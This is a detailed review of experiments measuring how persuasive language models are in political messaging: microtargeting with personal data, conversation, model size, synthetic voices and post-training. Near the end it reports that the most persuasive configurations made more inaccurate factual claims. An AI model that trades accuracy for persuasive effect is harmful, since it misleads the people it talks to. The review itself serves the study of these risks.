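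The comparison between true and false attributes is less conclusive. The pooled difference is 1.71 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +4.0 by the same method, so using a reader's true attributes could help considerably or not at all. However, the generic message was significantly more persuasive than the falsely tailored one, which had about half the effect (6.20 against 3.12 points, P = 0.016). This may be the paper's most practical result for campaigns with outdated or badly matched voter files.

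Dropouts are unlikely to explain these results. About 412 people, or 4%, stayed for at least ten seconds but left without giving their opinion, and some must have left before they saw any message. Hackenburg and Margetts calculated that differences in dropout between the groups could not have produced their findings.

### More attributes and particular attributes

If GPT-4 could use personal data well, it should presumably do better with nine attributes than with one. Hackenburg and Margetts estimated that each additional attribute changed the effect by +0.35 points on digital privacy (P = 0.066), +0.37 on China (P = 0.105), +0.06 on renewable energy (P = 0.738) and −0.27 on NATO (P = 0.205). The average change was +0.13 points (P = 0.20).

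At 0.13 points per attribute, going from one attribute to nine would add about 1 point, with an interval of roughly −0.5 to +2.6 points based on the P value. This estimate assumes that every attribute adds the same amount, so the team also compared the subgroups without that assumption. Messages based on nine attributes were not significantly more persuasive than those based on one (P = 0.805). There is no good evidence that more data helped, though a modest benefit remains possible.

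They also tested whether some attributes were more useful than others, and found no significant differences on any issue or overall (P = 0.689). The test was not well suited to isolating one attribute, so this result does not clearly conflict with the large advantage that Tappin and colleagues got from a single attribute such as party. GPT-4 received a random selection of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 attributes, so a message that included party also included, on average, 5.6 of the other nine. The ten estimates therefore came largely from the same messages and were bound to look similar. Only about 110 people, spread over four issues, can have received a message tailored to party alone.

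Hackenburg and Margetts acknowledged that they didn't analyze combinations of attributes. Age and gender together, for example, might be more useful than either would suggest separately.

People aged 46 or older were more persuaded by tailored messages than younger people were. Gender, education, party, political engagement and religion made no significant difference. One significant result among six characteristics could be due to chance, so the age difference needs to be tested again before concluding that older voters are especially susceptible.

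### Why tailoring might not have helped

Hackenburg and Margetts offered three explanations. The simplest is that tailoring messages to personal attributes is a poor strategy for these issues. The best argument for sanctions on China, for example, may appeal to nearly everybody, in which case writing a different one for nurses or Methodists would not help. This fits the older finding that people of different backgrounds respond to political messages in broadly similar ways.

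Another possibility is that GPT-4 misjudges what different groups believe and so chooses the wrong arguments for them. Hackenburg and Margetts cited an earlier evaluation that compared the answers of nine language models, six of them from OpenAI, with the opinions of 22 American demographic groups. None of the models represented those opinions accurately, even when the researchers told them to answer as a member of the group.

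GPT-4 could also represent a group's average opinion accurately and still write messages that suit its members poorly. Developers train models like GPT-4 on people's ratings of their answers, and there is some evidence that this training pushes a model towards the most common view within a group. Democrats disagree with each other about a great deal, so if GPT-4 writes every Democrat a message for the typical Democrat, many will get something stereotyped or off-putting.

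Tailoring made the messages less persuasive on China and perhaps on NATO. This fits better with GPT-4 misjudging people or reducing them to types than with people responding alike to every argument, in which case tailoring would have had no effect. Message length could also explain the result, because in 200 words every sentence that appeals to the reader's occupation or religion replaces one that could have made the general case. A tailored message could therefore be less persuasive even if GPT-4 understood the reader perfectly. The evidence is not conclusive, because the shorter instructions for the generic messages may also have contributed.

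Testing the explanations would require changing the persuader. If human experts given the same ten attributes were also no more persuasive than a generic message, the problem would probably be the strategy. If a model did better after training on records of how different people had responded to arguments, the problem would be that GPT-4 lacked such information. Hackenburg and Margetts recommended future research on training models further for microtargeting. They tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and said their result was probably a lower bound on what language models can achieve with personal data.

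Margetts said in the University of Oxford's announcement, *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, that the finding went some way towards challenging "grand claims" by technology leaders about microtargeting with language models. This is fair if the claims are about giving a model a voter's basic details and asking for a message, but the finding is weaker evidence about systems built specifically for persuasion.

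### The exchange with Teeny and Matz

In October 2024, PNAS published a critical letter by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study persuasion and marketing at Northwestern and Columbia. Its title, *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*, summarizes their objection. According to *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), Teeny and colleagues had already proposed in 2021, before language models became widespread, that researchers ask when microtargeting works instead of whether it does.

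*Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) restated the letter's two main objections: GPT-4 hadn't personalized the messages enough, and the ten attributes were "simple sociodemographics", so a null result was to be expected. Teeny and Matz preferred the "rich psychological characteristics" from their own research.

Hackenburg and Margetts conceded the point about weak personalization. They had asked participants whether the message would be most persuasive to someone politically and demographically similar to them or to someone different. Readers of truly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely to answer "somewhat similar" than readers of generic ones (P = 0.001), so most readers can't have noticed much tailoring.

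Still, this question is an imperfect test of how much GPT-4 tailored its messages, because GPT-4 was instructed to hide the tailoring. Weak tailoring also can't explain all the results. If the tailored messages had been nearly identical to the generic ones, they should have been equally persuasive, but on China they were much less so. On NATO, changing only the attributes from true to false made the messages 4.66 points less persuasive, so GPT-4 evidently changed its arguments enough to matter. Weak tailoring is a more plausible explanation for digital privacy, where true and false attributes produced identical effects.

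The objection about thin data is harder to assess. Hackenburg and Margetts called it "puzzling" and replied that decades of political science had shown that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and how people receive messages. They added that campaigns have this information but rarely know a voter's personality.

The point about availability is a good defense of the experiment's practical relevance, since a campaign manager wants to know what GPT-4 can do with a voter file and the experiment tested something close to that. But this defense doesn't address whether richer data would work better. The point about political attitudes is weaker than it looks, because an attribute can predict what people think without predicting which argument will persuade them. Republicans and Democrats may hold very different views on NATO and still find the same argument the most convincing,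 in which case tailoring by party wouldn't help.

Teeny and Matz's distinction between simple and rich data is also somewhat blurry. Three of the ten attributes were political, including ideology. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about Teeny and Matz's later work, lists political ideology among the psychological characteristics that should make personalization more effective, along with beliefs, values and personality traits. It says demographic information may be too broad to be very useful. By that classification, GPT-4 had information about at least one psychological characteristic for many of the readers.

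The critics' positive evidence came mostly from studies that didn't measure belief change. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones, across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found an advantage for political advertisements that matched the reader's openness to experience. A review of the field, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), noted that both papers measured how persuasive people found the messages, not whether the messages changed their beliefs. Earlier research had found only a fairly weak relationship between the two.

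In the tailored-message experiment, participants rated the tailored messages as slightly better suited to people like themselves than the generic ones, and the difference was statistically significant. But the generic messages had a higher average effect on participants' opinions. If Hackenburg and Margetts had asked only how well the messages suited participants, they could have reported that tailoring worked.

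This difference in outcomes also explains how the two sides could read the same literature differently. According to Kellogg Insight, the common theme of research on personalization with generative AI is that individualized messages do better than generic ones. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review of experiments with political messages, also reported that people rate tailored messages as more persuasive. But it found three experiments that had measured the effect on people's attitudes, and none showed a significant difference between targeted and untargeted messages.

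Jones and Bergen considered it premature to conclude that psychological data works better than demographic data, because the studies differ in too many other ways. That seems right, since these papers don't show whether Matz and colleagues' positive result came from using personality data or from asking for ratings. An experiment that gave GPT-4 both kinds of data about the same people and measured their opinions afterwards could separate the two explanations.

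Hackenburg and Margetts also objected that they had never claimed personalization was ineffective or that AI couldn't improve it, and quoted their original caveats. The paper does contain those caveats, but the caption above its main result states without qualification that "Political microtargeting does not enhance the persuasive influence of GPT-4", so the critics had some reason to protest. The reply concluded more cautiously that microtargeting with current models isn't guaranteed to make messages more persuasive, and that it may need richer data and more complex methods than many people had expected.

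Hackenburg had been more skeptical about richer data in the June interview. He thought personality estimates or browsing histories were unlikely to help much if the basic attributes didn't help at all, though he added that people shouldn't take his word for it. The experiment didn't include any such data, so it gives little support to either view.

By 2026, Teeny and Matz had turned their question into a framework for classifying experiments. Their article *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* sorts studies by the personal data they use, the complexity of the personalization and how the message is delivered. Hackenburg and Margetts tested single written messages tailored to up to nine self-reported demographic and political attributes at once. Hackenburg expected the form of delivery to matter most. He said in the interview that the model "has more room" to use information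 about a person in a longer conversation, and he thought it plausible, perhaps even likely, that tailoring would increase persuasion there.

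## Later PNAS experiments on dialogue, model size and voice

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which PNAS published in May 2025, Argyle, Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University had GPT-4 write messages for some participants and hold conversations with others, and also varied whether it used personal data. Neither conversation nor personal data made it clearly more persuasive. In two other PNAS experiments, researchers varied the model's size and the sound of its voice.

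### Four kinds of persuasion by GPT-4

Argyle and colleagues ran two online experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in the classroom with 1,819. Both samples roughly matched the census on gender, age and race, and had about as many Republicans as Democrats. Participants first answered three policy questions, such as whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, and gave details about themselves, including age, religion, party and ideology. In the treatment groups, GPT-4 then argued against the view they had expressed. Afterwards, everyone answered the three questions again.

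Each experiment had six groups of about 310 people:

| Group | Format | Did GPT-4 have the participant's details? |
|---|---|---|
| Board games (control) | One text | No |
| Board games (control) | Six-turn chat | No |
| Generic message | One text | No |
| Tailored message | One text | Yes |
| Direct persuasion | Six-turn chat | Yes |
| Motivational interview | Six-turn chat | Yes |

In the direct persuasion group, GPT-4 presented arguments and responded to the participant's replies. In the motivational interviewing group, the team told GPT-4 not to introduce any new arguments. Motivational interviewing is a counseling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

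The two kinds of conversation were a test of the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means the effort someone puts into thinking about a message. People who make little effort rely on superficial cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert, while people who think hard examine the reasons and come up with their own questions and objections. If those thoughts end up favoring the argument, they have in effect persuaded themselves, and the theory predicts a larger and longer-lasting change in their views. A conversation should encourage this kind of thinking because people have to reply.

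Thinking harder can also make people more resistant, since someone who hears an argument against a firm belief may look for objections. Motivational interviewing is meant to avoid this by giving people nothing to object to. The team therefore predicted that the motivational interview would persuade people most, followed by direct persuasion, the tailored message and the generic message.

The results didn't follow this order. The treatments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average compared with the control groups. The generic message, the tailored message and direct persuasion had similar effects. The motivational interview often did worst, and it had no significant effect on immigration. The results were similar when the team asked how likely participants were to vote for a candidate who held GPT-4's position.

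Because of a programming error in the immigration experiment, everyone who started with a neutral view got an argument for more immigration. The team had meant to choose the side at random. The error affected all treatments equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them.

### What the similar effects rule out

Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could detect differences between treatments larger than about 1.5 points. If this refers to the conventional 80% chance of detection, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two treatments extends about 1 point in either direction. That is precise on a 100-point scale, but it is a third of the total effect of 3 points. The 70% advantage that Tappin and colleagues found for targeted advertisements would have added about 2 points to such an effect, so Argyle's team would probably have detected it. They could easily have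 missed a 25% improvement, or 0.75 points. They concluded that any gains from tailoring or conversation would have to be very small, but a gain that is small in points could still be a sizable share of the effect.

The experiments also had no group in which GPT-4 held a conversation without personal data. Comparing the tailored and generic messages shows what the data add to a single text. Comparing direct persuasion with the tailored message shows roughly what conversation adds when GPT-4 already has the data, although GPT-4's instructions also differed in other ways. No comparison shows what the data add to a conversation, so the experiments can't answer the question that the debate study left open.

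To compare GPT-4's arguments, the team had a newer model, GPT-4o, summarize the core argument of each text or conversation in one sentence, then used software to map how similar the summaries were. Apart from the expected split between liberal and conservative arguments, the summaries from the different treatments overlapped strongly. The team welcomed this, because it meant that a difference in effect couldn't simply come from one treatment having better arguments. But it also suggests that the tailoring to different people was shallow. Tailoring is supposed to work by finding the argument that suits the reader, so it had little chance to help if GPT-4 made much the same case to everyone. One-sentence summaries are a coarse measure, though, and would miss a change of example or emphasis.

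The experiments are weaker evidence against the elaboration theory itself. None of the outcome questions measured how hard participants had thought, so six compulsory replies in a paid survey may not have made people think much harder than reading did. Argyle and colleagues acknowledged that elaboration may require more personal motivation than an experiment like theirs provides. They also measured opinions only right after the treatment, so they did not test the prediction that carefully considered changes of mind last longer.

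In the debate study, people seemed to talk themselves into the side they had to defend. The motivational interview was meant to use people's own reasoning to move them towards the opposite view, but it was less effective than simply giving them arguments. This fits the team's suggestion that the content of an argument matters more than tailoring or elaboration.

### Persuasion and tolerance of opponents

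GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view, so successful persuasion brought people's views closer to those of their political opponents. The team tested whether it also made people think better of those opponents, using four questions about what they call democratic reciprocity, the willingness to see people who disagree as reasonable and worthy of respect.

Tolerance rose significantly in only two of the eight comparisons with the control groups, those for the two kinds of conversation about education. Argyle and colleagues suggested that this was partly because GPT-4 often used tolerance of diversity as an argument in those conversations. On immigration, none of the four treatments significantly increased tolerance, even though three of them changed opinions on the policy.

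The same group had found the reverse in an earlier experiment, where help from a language model made political conversations between people more respectful without changing anyone's views on the issue. The two results suggest that agreeing with opponents and respecting them are fairly separate. A persuasive model could therefore narrow a policy disagreement without much changing the hostility between the two sides.

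### Model size and persuasive effect

Larger language models do better at many tasks, and industry leaders had warned that future models might become far more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, measured how much a model's size affects its persuasiveness. They recruited 25,982 American adults on Prolific in April and May 2024 and asked for their opinion on one of ten policies, such as abolishing the Electoral College or requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid. About 75% of participants first read a message of around 200 words written by one of 24 language models, 5% read a message written by a human, and 20% read nothing. The outcome was the average of the answers to four questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

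The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the numerical values that developers adjust during training. The team tested 22 publicly downloadable models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, along with two leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They gave the 22 open models the same post-training, on 10,000 examples of instructions and good answers, so that differences in post-training wouldn't be mistaken for effects of size.

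Each model wrote three messages on each policy, which makes 720 in total. By a rough calculation from the assignment probabilities, a message by one of the 14 smallest models had only about 12 readers, and a message by one of the two commercial models about 80. The effect of any single message is therefore very uncertain. The team first estimated all 720 effects, then fitted a regression that takes this uncertainty into account:

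persuasive effect = a + 1.26 × ln(N)

Here N is the number of parameters, ln is the natural logarithm and a is a constant. A message by a model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 points (interval 4.07 to 7.48). Because of the logarithm, the formula gives the same gain each time the model's size is multiplied by the same number. A tenfold increase adds

1.26 × ln(10) = 1.26 × 2.303 = 2.9 points

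with an interval from 1.5 to 4.3. This is what Hackenburg and colleagues mean by diminishing returns. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points at a cost of 63 billion parameters, and the next 2.9 points cost another 630 billion.

The 2.9 points are also an average over ten policies. The gain from a tenfold increase in size varied between policies with a standard deviation of 2 points, so it was probably close to zero on some policies and around 5 points on others.

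The effects of individual messages varied even more, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points after accounting for size, policy and model. Choosing a message one standard deviation better than average would therefore increase persuasion more than switching to a model ten times larger. To find such messages, a campaign would have to test each one on many more readers than this experiment did.

### Forecasts for larger models

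A logarithmic formula implies diminishing returns regardless of the data, so the team also tried other curves. A log-logistic curve, which levels off towards a maximum, fit best. According to this curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. On the logarithmic curve, with the main estimate of 2.9 points per tenfold increase, going from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters would add nearly 6 points. On a power law, which is also commonly used for language model performance, it would add perhaps as much as 5. The team tested each curve by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its result from the others. The average errors were 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic curve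 and 1.51 for the power law. These errors are too close for the data from 24 models to rule out the larger forecasts.

Direct comparisons between models somewhat support the flatter curve. The logarithmic formula predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters should be about 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion. But neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The developers of the two commercial models hadn't published the models' sizes, so the team assumed 300 billion parameters for each. If they are closer to 1.7 trillion, as unconfirmed reports suggest, persuasiveness would increase even less with size.

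### Why the larger models did better

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for message features that might explain the advantage of larger models. Length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language didn't significantly predict which models were persuasive. Only a feature the team called task completion did. A message got one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Two researchers scored a sample of 200 messages by hand. GPT-4 agreed with their scores 96% of the time and then scored the whole set.

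Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less were not persuasive, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. When the team adjusted for task completion, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The simplest interpretation is that the smallest models often failed to write a coherent argument for the right position, and that larger models were more persuasive mostly because they avoided such failures. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so larger models couldn't improve on their task completion.

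However, the team hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and researchers can't randomly assign coherence to a language model. Larger models may also know more facts or choose better examples, and both would tend to accompany a high score. The team said that its design was not suited to establishing why size matters and that readers should treat the explanation as tentative.

Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the commercial ones. In a pilot study with 2,325 people, 10,000 publicly available training examples were enough to make a small Llama model as persuasive as the version that Meta, its developer, had trained much more extensively. If small models write messages nearly as well as large ones, anyone can cheaply produce political messages in bulk.

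All 24 were 2024-era models writing static messages, without information about the reader or special training in persuasion. The team estimated a ceiling of about 12 points under those conditions and noted that training a model to persuade could raise it. Giving the open models identical post-training made the comparison of sizes fairer, but it meant the team couldn't measure what better post-training would add. A 2025 *Science* study of 19 models took up that question. The ceiling also doesn't apply to conversation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that more recent systems have out-persuaded professional canvassers and champion debaters in conversation.

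### Male and female voices on the telephone

In 2026, Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young and Purdue published a PNAS experiment in which a language model argued with people by telephone. They wanted to know why, in many studies, women have less political influence than men. This is hard to answer with human speakers because a woman's voice, her word choice and her listeners' expectations normally occur together. With a language model, researchers can present the same kind of argument in a man's or a woman's voice.

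One explanation for the gap is role congruity theory, which holds that speakers lose authority when they don't fit listeners' expectations about men's and women's roles. Many people associate national defense with men and care for the poor with women, so a woman arguing about defense might be at a disadvantage. An earlier experiment, *Perceived gender and political persuasion*, gave this idea some support. During the 2020 Democratic primaries, researchers had people discuss politics on an anonymous text platform and gave some of them an avatar of the opposite gender. Women had less influence than men in mixed conversations with accurate avatars, but presenting women as men didn't increase their influence and may have reduced it. The researchers suspected that people lost influence when their writing style didn't match the gender shown.

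Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, reports that Busby's team recruited roughly 4,300 American adults through the survey company Verasight in May and June 2025. Participants first answered three questions about government spending on defense and three about aid to the poor, such as whether the spending does more harm than good. The team combined each set of answers into a single score, then randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss defense and half to discuss aid, balancing the groups by gender and party.

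The calls lasted two to three minutes, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report on the study in the Russian newspaper Век. Software transcribed what the participant said, GPT-4o composed a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents spoke it. The caller asked about the participant's position and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. The team measured opinions again after the call.

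On average, participants moved towards the caller's position, and the voice's apparent gender made no significant difference. They moved more on defense than on aid to the poor. Women moved more than men, but the team could not randomly assign participants' gender, so this difference may reflect something else that varies between men and women, such as how firmly they held their original opinions.

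If the split was even, about 2,150 people heard each kind of voice, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between voices of about 0.09 standard deviations. That is about 2 points on a 100-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25. The survey before the call should have made smaller differences detectable, because comparing people with their own earlier answers removes much of the noise. A large overall advantage for male voices is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a difference of a point or less.

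The evidence that some female voices did worse is more tentative. *The Sound of Persuasion*, an abstract on the Brigham Young lab's website about an experiment with the same design and number of participants, reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and no such penalty for male voices. Век describes the drop as small, and the subgroup analysis that found it as exploratory and in need of further testing. The small size of the subgroups justifies this caution. If the participants were evenly divided between the two issues and the two sides of each, only about 540 people heard a female voice argue for each position, and the smallest difference the team could reliably detect was twice as large as for the whole sample.

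Participants also knew in advance that the caller was an AI, although it didn't repeat this during the conversation. Dolan cites earlier research showing that people apply gender stereotypes to chatbots, but they may apply them less strongly than they do to humans. The experiment therefore can't show that women who call voters are as persuasive as men.

It also can't show whether a spoken conversation is more persuasive than a written one, because every participant heard a voice. To test that, researchers would have to give some participants the same conversation with GPT-4o as text.

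## Whether personal data adds persuasive power

GPT-4 seemed to profit from personal data in debates but not in single messages. The two experiments compared GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it in different ways:

| | Debate study | Tailored-message study |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Short live debate | One message of about 200 words |
| Comparison group | Same instructions, without the data | Shorter instructions, without the data |
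| Data supplied | All six attributes | One to nine of ten attributes |
| Outcome | One answer from 1 to 5, after arguing for an assigned side | Average support on five questions, from 0 to 100 |
| Topics | 30 | 4 |
| People with and without data | 150 and 150 | About 5,500 and 1,370 |

GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each of the debate's three stages, so it had less room for tailored arguments than in a 200-word message. A greater opportunity to use personal data therefore probably doesn't explain why the results differed. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference either, since Hackenburg and Margetts found no clear benefit from supplying more attributes.

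### The debate result in percentage points

The two results are easier to compare on the same scale. In the debate study's linear analysis, the advantage of GPT-4 with data over humans was 9 points out of 100, and the matching odds ratio was 1.812. The odds ratio for GPT-4 with data against GPT-4 without it was 1.487. If points are roughly proportional to the logarithm of the odds ratio, the data added

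9 × ln(1.487) / ln(1.812) = 9 × 0.397 / 0.594 = 6.0 points

The same conversion gives an interval from about −0.4 to +12.5 points. It includes zero because the team's *Author Correction* of September 2026 raised the P value for this comparison from 0.04 to 0.07. The interval for the tailored messages was about −3.6 to +0.85. The two intervals overlap between −0.4 and +0.85, so a small benefit or none is consistent with both experiments.

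If the true benefit is that small, the debate study overestimated it by chance. The corrected interval implies a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the estimate had to reach 6.4 points, slightly more than it did, to be statistically significant. An experiment of this size can detect a 1-point gain only by overestimating it more than sixfold. If the true gain is half a point, about one such experiment in twenty would still produce an estimate of 6 points or more. That is uncommon, but studies with striking results are more likely to become well known.

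The experiments may also have measured different things. People in the debates had just written an argument for their assigned side, which readers of a single message had not. Writing it tended to harden their views, and personal data could have helped GPT-4 counter this. The tailored messages may also have been at a small disadvantage, because readers were 3 percentage points more likely to attribute them to an AI than the generic ones. Messages tailored to true attributes were 1.7 points more persuasive than those tailored to false ones, which is closer to the debate result but doesn't show that tailoring beats a generic message.

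### Personality and values

Salvi and colleagues expected that GPT-4 could be even more persuasive if it knew people's personality traits or moral values. Other researchers had already tried this with GPT-3 and early versions of ChatGPT.

In most of their studies, Matz and colleagues showed people advertisements or political appeals that a model had written for different personalities or moral outlooks, and gave them a psychological questionnaire. For example, the more extraverted participants were, the more they preferred an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts to one written for introverts. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted which iPhone advertisement people preferred, but agreeableness didn't. Matching an appeal for climate action to a person's moral outlook worked when the appeal stressed loyalty, fairness or authority, but not when it stressed care or purity. Of the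 33 effects the team tested, 20 were significant. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no significant difference.

A text matched to its reader can persuade better than a mismatched one but no better than a generic one, as with GPT-4's messages about NATO. Matz and colleagues compared personalized and generic advertisements in only one study, of 297 people whose personality scores the researchers already had. ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement that suited their most distinctive trait. For a weekend in Rome, people rated the personalized version 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they would pay $117 more. For Nike sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, and neither was significant.

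Effects also tended to be larger on ratings than on what people said they would pay. In the team's preregistered study, each of 320 participants saw one iPhone advertisement and one climate speech. They rated matching texts as more effective, but didn't say they would spend or donate significantly more. Willingness to pay was only a stated intention in these studies, since nobody paid anything.

For *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real political advertisements from Facebook in two versions, one for people high in openness to experience and one for people low in it. British participants rated how persuasive the advertisements were on a scale from 1 to 5. The team measured the mismatch between a person and an advertisement as

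mismatch = |z(person) − z(advertisement)|

where z is the openness score in standard deviations from the average. With ChatGPT's advertisements, each additional standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.03 points (interval 0.02 to 0.04). With GPT-3's, the effect was 0.01 points and not significant. The original advertisements had shown effects of 0.07 and 0.08 points, so the models' versions depended less on a match with the reader's personality than the human ones did.

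Simchon and colleagues calculated that personality matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But they counted anyone who rated the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded, whether or not that person's opinion had changed. They defended this measure by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. Squaring the correlation gives 0.17, so ratings account for only about a sixth of the variation in either, and a slightly better rating is weak evidence that someone's opinion changed.

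*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes related studies in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it discussed charitable giving. This changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their decisions to donate.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) both describe the findings on personalization as conflicting. Psychological tailoring has succeeded most clearly in ratings, while experiments that measured opinions before and after persuasion, or against a control group, have found small benefits or none.

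### A test with 77,000 responses

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the most precise test of whether personal data makes language models more persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments on Prolific and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. They used 19 language models to persuade participants, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time.

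Each participant in the treatment groups discussed one of 707 political issues with a model for 2 to 10 turns. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen in advance. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the model, its post-training, its strategy and whether it used personal data.

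The researchers tried three ways of using the data. In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it to the model's instructions. In the second, they also trained models on conversations that came with this kind of information and nine further details, including age, gender, education, party and how important the issue was to the person. In the second and third experiments, a separate model used the same kind of information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

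Personal data increased the average persuasive effect by 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of the 8.5-point effect without the data. No method of personalization added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

All of these comparisons took place in conversation, so conversation alone doesn't make personal data very useful. Conversation did make the models more persuasive in general, moving opinions 2.9 points more than a 200-word message for GPT-4o and 3.6 points more for GPT-4.5. The smaller experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had found no clear advantage for conversation. When the team contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later, the advantage had faded, with an effect of 3.2 points for a conversation with GPT-4o and 3.0 points for its 200-word message.

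Conversation may make personal data less valuable, because people tell the model what they think as they talk. In the first experiment, the personal data was an opinion and the reasons for it, which participants could easily have repeated in the conversation. People in the debate study argued for an assigned side, so GPT-4 could learn little about their real views from what they said. Personal data could therefore have been more useful there than in an ordinary conversation. Testing this would require giving a model the same data in both assigned-side debates and ordinary conversations.

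Hackenburg and colleagues did not give the models personality scores or measurements of people's values. However, one of the eight strategies they tested, moral reframing, told the model to connect its position to the participant's core moral values. This strategy was significantly less persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. This is some evidence against tailoring to values, although the model had to guess them.

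### Gains from training and prompting

The abstract of the *Science* paper gives gains of up to 51% from post-training and 27% from prompting. These percentages have different baselines, so they are easier to compare in points:

| Change | Effect before the change | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, one small open model | About 6 | About 3 | 51% |
| Reward model, small and large open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
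| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times the training computation (forecast) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest. In the preprint, they reported that choosing replies this way raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 to 9 points. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points (P = 0.23).

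The reward model helped commercial models only slightly more than personal data helped models on average. The team suggested that commercial models write more consistent replies, which would give the reward model less to choose from. The developers' own post-training seems to matter more. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the team believed the two were the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

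Post-training can add several times as much persuasive power as personal data, but the amount depends heavily on the method and the model. An instruction to use facts and evidence, which anyone can write, was nearly as effective as the best result from the reward model.

### More claims and lower accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found that information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, explained much of the variation in persuasiveness. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 such claims, and its counts correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.87). Telling models to use facts and evidence produced the most claims and the largest persuasive effect. Under this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

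Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

One possible reason personal data adds so little persuasive power is that people of different ages and parties respond to the same facts in similar ways. If so, finding another relevant fact would make a model's message more persuasive than knowing who will read it.

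The evidence for this mechanism is strong but not conclusive, because the team randomly assigned strategies rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change the tone or organization of a conversation. The reward model's 2.3-point gain also needs further explanation. The model added an average of 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations, which at 0.30 points each would account for only about 0.35 points.

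The more persuasive conversations also tended to be less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated every claim from 0 to 100, and the team counted scores above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the team told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

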